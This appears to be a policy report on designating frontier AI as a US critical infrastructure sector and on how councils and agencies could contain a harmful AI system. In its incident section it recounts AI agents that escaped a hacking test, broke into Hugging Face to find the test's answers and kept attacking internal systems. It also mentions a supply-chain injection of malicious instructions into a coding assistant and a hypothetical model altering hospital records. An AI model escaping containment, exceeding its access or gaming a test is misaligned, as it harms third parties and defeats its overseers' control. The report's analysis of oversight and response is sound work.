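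A later open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, had signatories as varied as Anthropic, Google, Citi, Visa and the chipmaker AMD. It asked governments to pay for cyber defence at essential services that cannot afford it, and AI companies to give those services models, money and training, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*. A small water utility would probably gain more from this help than from a new council in Washington.

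In Congress, Senator Mark Warner's bill would add threats from AI to the existing sectors' plans without creating a new sector.

### Does frontier AI meet the four criteria?

The criteria CISA wrote for the 2021 review of the sectors require an industry's systems to belong together and serve a common function. The companies that train frontier models easily meet this requirement because they make similar products and sell them to the same kinds of customer.

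ARI's wider sector is harder to define. It would include organisations and facilities whose "primary purpose" is AI, but a large cloud data centre may run AI models alongside ordinary websites and databases. Such a data centre could belong to the sector one year and not the next. But officials have accepted looser groupings before, such as transportation.

**Debilitating effects.** To show that the country depends on AI, ARI cites the armed forces' use of AI for targeting in Iran and a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees said they used AI applications daily or several times a week. These examples show that AI is widely used, but not that essential work would stop without it. Some of ARI's examples also have little to do with frontier models. Banks, for instance, have used AI to detect fraud for more than a decade.

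The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two leading models, Mythos and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic restored access on 30 June (Hersman, 2026, *Before the Next Mythos Moment*). Officials probably would not have done this if they had expected the loss to be debilitating. But customers could still use other models, so the episode is weak evidence about the effects of an outage at several developers at once.

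A hidden fault could be worse than an outage. In July 2025 an attacker slipped malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because of a syntax error. If an attacker similarly corrupted a frontier model, the damage could spread to many of the products other companies had built on it. Frontier AI therefore probably meets this criterion already, and the case will get stronger as more organisations hand over work they can no longer easily do themselves.

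ARI argues that space companies already answered to the Pentagon or the Federal Communications Commission, while no agency has comparable authority over AI. It also quotes one reason officials gave for leaving out the bioeconomy, that its risks "were not unique enough to merit a new sector". ARI thinks AI's risks are unique enough, because attackers can steal a model's weights or poison its training data.

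AI companies have some rules to follow. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* lists commitments to the White House, testing agreements with the American and British governments, a European code of practice, and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. But the federal arrangements are voluntary, and the Washington research institute CNAS (2025) found that the government was still "playing catch-up" with a handful of companies that had most of the expertise.

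This is the easiest criterion for frontier AI to meet, although designation would not supply the missing rules.

A clear benefit of a sector partnership is that a lead agency would have a continuing duty to understand the industry. Hospitals and banks would also know which officials to call about a faulty model. At present, a developer has to choose among several offices.

CISA's criterion is what a formal partnership would add to existing cooperation. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, a paper from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, points out that security agencies can already share threat intelligence with AI companies. The companies also exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, and the largest can get a Cabinet secretary on the phone. The case for a sector is weakest on this point. Supporters would need to name something useful that officials could do only after designation.

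### A few developers or the whole supply chain?

The Institute for Security and Technology estimates that there are about five frontier developers. Their engineers know the models well enough to discuss a dangerous fault in detail. A sector this small would be easy to define but very different from the existing sixteen, which cover whole industries. A subsector of information technology, or a working group, might suit frontier AI better.

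Five developers also could not solve many of the physical problems that worry ARI. In March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. In the United States, damage to one of the specialised substations that supply AI data centres could shut a site down for months, and most sites have only short-term backup power. ARI also warns that if many data centres disconnected from the grid at once, the sudden drop in demand could destabilise a region's electricity supply.

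A wider sector would include the data centre operators who have to plan for these dangers. The case for calling it critical would also be stronger, because losing its buildings and chips could stop several companies' models at once. But it would be less coherent, and the electricity and communications sectors already deal with many of the same risks, so a utility that supplies a data centre might have to attend two sets of meetings about the same equipment.

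The narrow version is better suited to dealing with harmful behaviour by a model, and the wide version to keeping AI services running. If one council handled both, chipmakers and power companies could outnumber the few members able to explain what a model was doing.

### Rebecca Hersman's threat fusion centre

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, proposed a more specialised body in July 2026. Her AI threat fusion centre would let frontier developers and intelligence agencies share classified information about people who might misuse AI. It would start with biological weapons, because companies and officials already have some ways to share information about cyberattacks but no equivalent for biology.

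Suppose a developer notices an account asking a series of worrying questions about a virus, but cannot tell whether the user is a student or belongs to a dangerous group. An intelligence agency knows that a group has been buying laboratory equipment, but cannot see what its members ask a chatbot. Staff with security clearances at the centre could put the two facts together.

The centre would also run classified tests of models and pass on warnings in a crisis. Companies would send it suspicious prompts, evidence of foreign targeting and findings about what their models can do, but not user logs that identify people. Hersman would keep it separate from police work and from spying abroad. Companies and the government would share its governance.

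She acknowledges that clearances take a long time and that only US citizens could get them, which excludes many AI researchers. She also notes that export-control laws can make it a crime to pass on information that might help someone build a weapon, so a company that finds a dangerous capability may decide it is safer to say nothing. Congress might have to change those laws.

Hersman also wants to bar the government from punishing companies based on what they share. Developers would probably report more with that protection, but a careless company could use it to avoid penalties. Congress could reduce this risk by copying the 2002 infrastructure information law, which protects a company's submission but not the same facts if an agency finds them independently.

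A presidential memorandum in June had given agencies 120 days to build security partnerships with AI companies, and Hersman suggested that they include the centre in that work. It is unclear whether they did.

### Comparing the options

| Option | How soon could it start? | Authority needed | Likely members | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sector | The President could act at any time, but the last review took more than two years | A presidential memorandum | Frontier developers, and perhaps chip, data centre and cloud companies | No power to set binding rules |
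| Subsector of information technology | Quickly, if officials agree | A presidential memorandum, or possibly a decision by the Secretary of Homeland Security | Mainly model developers | Power and chip suppliers would mostly remain elsewhere |
| ANCHOR-CI cross-sector council | Quickly, if CISA has the staff | None beyond what CISA already has | Developers, plus hospitals, banks, utilities and others that CISA approves | A Secretary could abolish it |
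| AI-ISAC | The government's version was still not open in early December 2026 | None, if companies set it up themselves | Companies that choose to join | It can send warnings but does not settle policy |
| Hersman's fusion centre | Probably months, because of clearances and secure facilities | An agency to run it, and perhaps new legal protections | Frontier developers and intelligence agencies | It has little to offer when a model causes harm without a malicious user |

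A cross-sector council looks like the best first step. It could bring a developer together with the hospitals that use its models, and CISA could create it without deciding exactly which companies belong to the AI industry. Matt Hayden, a former senior Department of Homeland Security official, told Johnson that ANCHOR-CI lets CISA call such meetings quickly when a new threat appears. CISA's director could also add a developer to an existing sector's council.

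The council would need a definite task, such as agreeing on how developers should warn hospitals and banks about a dangerous model. The President could still create a sector later, even if the council did this well. If it failed because no agency had taken responsibility for the industry, that would be a good reason to create one.

The AI-ISAC would send routine warnings to many companies and Hersman's centre would handle secrets that very few people could see, so both could work alongside a council. A subsector makes more sense as a replacement for a full sector, because it would give developers their own council without officials having to redraw the boundaries of energy, communications and manufacturing.

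### A standards body for AI

None of these options would let the government keep a dangerous model off the market. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed something closer to a regulator. He wants a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises.

Developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then required for releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved itself. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that, within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

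Nguyen and colleagues support the idea but worry about its independence. They compare it to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose products they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to stay independent by having more public than industry members on its board, but even public members can develop conflicts of interest. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for deciding what counts as safe.

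A standards body would not make a council unnecessary, because it would do most of its work before models are released. Someone would still have to coordinate hospitals, banks and agencies if a model that had passed its tests later went wrong. But a standards body could make AI companies take basic precautions, as separate bodies already can alongside the electricity and financial councils.

### Agency rivalry and the lesson of space

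Hayden expects a "turf war" over who leads on AI security. The Commerce and Treasury departments have taken larger roles in AI policy under Trump. OpenAI's plan would strengthen Commerce, while ARI's co-author favours CISA. Two agencies could share the job, as they do in transportation and in food. CISA could handle attacks and warn other industries, while the Commerce centre examined the models. They would still need to agree in advance which of them would lead when it was unclear whether an attacker or the model itself had caused an incident.

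Hayden's experience with space suggests how hard that agreement could be. He said everyone in government has to agree on one lead agency, which makes it very difficult to finish the necessary documents. ARI replies that AI has a better case for designation because it lacks the regulators that space had. That is true, but agencies could accept that AI needs a sector and still spend years arguing over who should run it. A President who cared enough could choose the agency.

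Bob Kolasky, the former CISA official, expects the government to eventually designate companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But he warned against adding another sector and telling it to work like the rest, because the existing sixteen are "all over the place". GAO's audits support him. Frontier developers are richer and fewer than water utilities, so their council would probably be easier to run. But if CISA led the sector, it would have to assign people from its reduced staff, and the weaker sectors might get even less attention.

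### Who would benefit from designation?

If five developers met officials regularly in private, they could steer security standards towards practices they already followed and smaller rivals could not afford. They could also persuade officials that a model was too important to switch off. A council can only advise, but officials may rely heavily on its advice when the government has few experts of its own.

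Including customers would help, since a hospital harmed by a faulty model would have good reason to challenge its developer. Officials could also publish the council's recommendations and invite independent researchers, although ANCHOR-CI does not guarantee them a place.

Another objection is that taxpayers would protect companies that create much of the risk. Johnson reported that designation can bring free security software, threat intelligence and help after an attack. ARI's memorandum would add coordinated financing and faster construction permits. The largest AI companies can pay for much of their own security.

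The best reply is that the public would suffer too if a foreign government stole a model's weights or corrupted a model that hospitals used. The government helps protect banks for a similar reason, even though they also take risks for profit, and it supervises them in return. Similarly, it could offer its most valuable help only to AI developers that report serious incidents promptly and let government scientists test their models.

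### The antitrust dispute

Any council of frontier developers would bring together companies that compete for the same customers. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

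An agreement between rivals to hold back a product raises antitrust concerns because customers may pay more or get something worse. Chief executives can say similar things in public without having agreed on anything, so the subscribers may struggle to prove their case. Regular private meetings could give future plaintiffs more evidence, even if the companies discussed only safety.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work did not need to wait for one. Both positions are reasonable, because the legal risk depends on what the companies discuss. The 2015 information-sharing law, while it remains in force, protects warnings about cyberattacks but would not protect an agreement to postpone new models.

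In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the problem for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution makes sense, since developers could misuse a broad exemption to keep prices high or shut out a smaller rival. Guidance also has a precedent in a joint policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department issued in 2014. Hersman cites it as evidence that companies can share information without breaking antitrust law if they design the arrangement well. She suggests that they send anonymised data to a separate body rather than to one another.

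Guidance would probably be enough for a council that shared warnings and planned for emergencies. Companies' lawyers would then know which discussions regulators considered safe. But customers could still sue, as the chatbot subscribers did, and a court could disagree with the regulators.

A joint slowdown is much riskier. OpenAI said in October that pacing AI development would need "collective action among frontier labs" as well as government intervention, and promised detailed proposals. If developers agreed on a delay among themselves, they would invite the kind of lawsuit they already face, and sector status would not protect them. The legal risk would be lower if Congress gave an agency the power to order a delay, because each company could then obey the order without making a deal with its rivals.

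## Could a council help to contain a harmful AI system?

Companies and officials set up sector councils to keep services running and protect them from outside threats such as storms and hackers. On the electricity industry's emergency calls, every chief executive wants the power back on. Containing a harmful AI system may instead mean switching a service off, and the company that runs it may be the source of the harm. That company would also hold most of the evidence and lose the most money from a shutdown.

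Two cases from the summer of 2026 show what happens without a council. In June, the government used an export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models within hours. In July, OpenAI took days to discover that its AI agents had broken into another company.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. Without being told to, agents running on those models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

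The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 to 7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have compromised one of its internal systems, takes the system offline, and resumes testing two days later |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack and says it has told law enforcement, but does not know whose model was responsible |
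| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen passwords and keys, and the two companies realise they are investigating the same attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face, the victim, had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI alerted it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). OpenAI said the article contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

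OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to the tests but advised that they didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

A council could probably have saved a few days. Hugging Face told OpenAI on 20 July that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its investigation. If Hugging Face could have shared its evidence with every frontier developer on 16 July, and each had agreed to check its own records, OpenAI might have recognised the server at once. The break-in was already over by then, but OpenAI's agents were still attacking its internal systems on 19 July.

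A council would have been much less likely to prevent the break-in. Only OpenAI could see the June warnings, and its own staff did not understand how serious they were.

### What government bodies did

At first, the government mostly watched. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reported that Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. There is no public sign that any agency asked the other AI developers to check their systems. Forkast reported that CISA added two software flaws to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit, but not until 27 August.

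In a letter published by House Homeland Security Democrats (2026), the Republican and Democratic leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked for the agents' logs. He later called OpenAI's reply of 31 August "insufficient" because the company had not released the logs.

State laws did not help much either. California requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but an official in the state's emergency office told a hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. California, New York and Illinois define these incidents in the same way, and three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but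 only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A report is meant to start an investigation, but a company might need to investigate for weeks before it knew whether the risk was materially greater.

OpenAI now wants California to strengthen its AI law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena in August (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)), and California's attorney general announced an investigation, Mission Local reported. These actions may make developers more careful, but they all came after the attack ended.

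Private companies organised some help themselves. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, brought corporate security chiefs together and issued emergency guidance. A sector council could do the same, and it would also let agencies add what they knew.

### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, at about 1 p.m., the White House reportedly called Anthropic, told it that its newest models threatened national security, and gave it roughly 90 minutes to disable them (eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*). In a formal letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone.

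In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic said the government's letter did not give specific details of the danger. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around the models' safeguards. TechSpot reported that Amazon researchers had revealed the weakness. Anthropic considered it minor and said other companies' models had similar ones. Rival developers on a council could have told officials whether that was true, though each would have had a commercial interest in the answer.

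The Commerce Department often sends private letters telling chip companies that they need a licence for particular exports. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The department had long held that using software remotely is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not already have had it. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

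Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global (2026)). On 26 June, the department let about 100 approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, including some that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day (Bove (2026)).

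The order worked quickly, but it became a complete shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones. A developer that could tell them apart might obey a similar order and keep serving every American hospital. Export controls are therefore an unreliable way to stop a model that is doing damage in the United States.

The sudden withdrawal also left businesses rushing to find alternatives, according to Capacity's *Fable5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026). Five senators sent the administration a letter asking who makes these decisions, how a company can challenge one, and how officials would avoid cutting off infrastructure operators (U.S. Senate, 2026).

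### Mengesha's case for planning together

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers have put most of their effort into preventing harm and very little into agreeing on what everyone should do when prevention fails. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and regulators would each have to act in a crisis, but none of them knows what the others plan to do. Companies neglect this work because they would bear the costs while everyone shared the benefits, and because they prefer not to commit themselves in advance.

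Mengesha borrows from three other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so people do not have to argue about terms in an emergency. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time. In American infrastructure, SRMAs bring companies together through existing channels.

The paper proposes a Scenario Response Registry for AI. An independent panel would write scenarios, and each organisation would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do, and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Companies with good plans might get easier access to government contracts, and those that failed to act as promised could forfeit a bond.

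The Hugging Face case supports the basic idea. Developers could have agreed in advance to check their own systems within a day of any reported attack by unidentified AI agents. OpenAI and Hugging Face took four days to make the connection after Hugging Face's announcement. However, such a plan helps only once someone has noticed a problem and recognised that the plan covers it. Mengesha acknowledges that AI incidents are much harder to categorise than disease outbreaks or nuclear accidents.

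Mengesha also warns that the panel could choose the wrong scenarios, that companies could file plans they do not intend to follow, and that a full registry could create false confidence. The borrowed models also have weaknesses. Many countries cannot fully carry out the health regulations, and GAO found that most SRMAs do not know whether their work makes companies safer.

The paper argues that it is better to set up an imperfect system now than to wait for a perfect one. That seems right if organisations regularly practise their plans together, because an exercise would expose plans that have no substance. A basic registry needs only some scenarios, regular exercises, willing participants and a body to review the plans, and a council could provide all of these without new legislation.

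### The first 72 hours

Suppose Juniper, the imaginary developer from the earlier example, updates a model that thousands of hospitals and banks use. The new version starts changing records it should only read. Suppose also that CISA has already created a cross-sector council of developers, cloud companies, hospitals and banks.

| Step | What the council could do | What needs legal power | What nobody can now do |
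|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Compare reports from different industries | Making Juniper search its records and report what it finds | See everywhere the model is in use |
| First call | Gather the right people within hours | Making Juniper attend and answer questions | Rely on an agreed rule about which agency leads |
| Shared diagnosis | Combine the victims' evidence and bring in outside experts | Obtaining Juniper's logs or the model itself | Count on explaining the model's behaviour within three days |
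| Restricting access | Warn users and recommend limits | Ordering Juniper to stop | Recall every copy that has left Juniper's control |
| Fallback | Share manual procedures and look for spare capacity | Making a rival serve hospitals before its own customers | Replace the model everywhere overnight |
| Restoration | Agree on tests for the repaired model | Keeping the model offline if Juniper disagrees | Guarantee that the fault will not return |

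On day one, a hospital in Ohio finds wrong drug doses in its records, and a bank in Texas finds that it has sent some payments twice. Each blames its own software and warns its industry's ISAC. Nobody connects the two incidents until someone asks which AI models had access to the damaged systems.

The council could make that a standard question in every ISAC's reports. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, similarly recommend a common format for security alerts about AI agents.

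CISA calls an emergency meeting that evening. Juniper attends because staying away would look bad, but its lawyers advise it to say little. The hospitals and banks need part of the call to themselves so they can speak freely about a company they depend on. Juniper's rivals should also leave before anyone discusses whether to stop using its model, since competitors who took part in that decision could face an antitrust claim.

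On **day two**, the hospitals and banks compare dates and find that the damage began after the update. They still don't know whether someone tampered with the model, Juniper made an ordinary mistake, or the model was pursuing a goal nobody had given it. If the cause is a flaw in another company's software, they can report it through Gold Eagle, but Juniper has most of the evidence about the model.

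Juniper could limit what outsiders learn. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, study 18 days of its agents' activity. According to Mission Local, the researchers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. They published their findings more than five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

Developers on the council could also approve trusted investigators before an emergency, so that safeguards do not block their work. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own computers. OpenAI gave the company special access to its models only after the two had made the connection (OpenAI, 2026).

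Users can restrict the model before anyone has diagnosed the problem. A hospital, for example, can let it read records but not change them, without anyone's permission. This would be the most useful step for the council to recommend on the second day, if not the first. A small clinic may not know how to do it, but Juniper could probably change the setting for every customer at once.

If Juniper refuses, the council can only try to persuade it. Officials could send another export-control letter, but a court might rule that a law about foreign access does not cover damage to American hospitals. In Australia, the Minister for Home Affairs could probably order Juniper to stop.

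On day three, some hospitals return to paper records, which works for a few days if staff have practised. Others want to switch to a rival's model, but the rival may not have enough computing capacity, and connecting a new model safely to patient records takes time. The council could have asked hospitals months earlier which services they could not run by hand, which would at least show who needed help first.

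That evening, Juniper says it has fixed the problem. The hospitals should be sceptical, because OpenAI resumed its tests two days after discovering that agents had compromised an internal system, and the break-in at Hugging Face began four days later. The council could have agreed that hospitals would first try a repaired model on copies of their records. Banks already have a similar framework for reconnecting to a supplier after an attack. But the council could not stop Juniper from immediately restoring the model for its other customers.

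It may also be hard to confirm that the faulty version is gone. On 23 July, OpenAI staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack. Six days later, the company found another version still running.

### If anyone can download the model

If Juniper had published the model's weights, no one could withdraw the model. Platforms such as Hugging Face could remove their copies, and cloud companies could refuse to run it, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it. A US law could force American companies to help, but it would do little about copies on servers abroad. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote the state's AI safety law, told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" because so many models are already freely available.

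A council could still help a lot if the harm was accidental. Hospitals running their own copies would want to stop the damage, so a clear warning might be enough. Independent researchers could also examine the model without Juniper's permission, which could help to find the cause sooner.

A warning would not stop someone deliberately using the model to attack hospitals. Covino and colleagues propose an exchange in which the main AI and cloud companies would work together to detect and disrupt hostile agents. A council could help to set this up, but attackers using their own computers could avoid it. Hospitals would then have to rely mainly on their ordinary defences.

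### Which jobs suit a council?

A council is well suited to work that its members want done but cannot do alone. It can connect reports from different industries, get the right people on a call, spread warnings, plan fallbacks and agree on how to reconnect a repaired model. Rehearsing these tasks may be its most valuable job, because a company is more likely to make promises before it knows that its own model is at fault.

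A council is poorly suited to investigating one of its members or deciding whether that member may keep selling a model. The developer has too much to lose, its rivals have too much to gain, and the hospitals that use the model may be too dependent on it to judge it fairly. Those jobs need an agency with the legal power to demand reports and logs and to order a temporary shutdown, and a court that can review the order quickly.

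Such an agency would still need a council's advice. Before the agency ordered a shutdown, the council could tell it which hospitals would lose a service they could not replace, so that the agency could exempt them or give them time to prepare. In June, Anthropic had to cut off every user of Mythos 5 within hours, and organisations that defend critical infrastructure waited two weeks to regain access.
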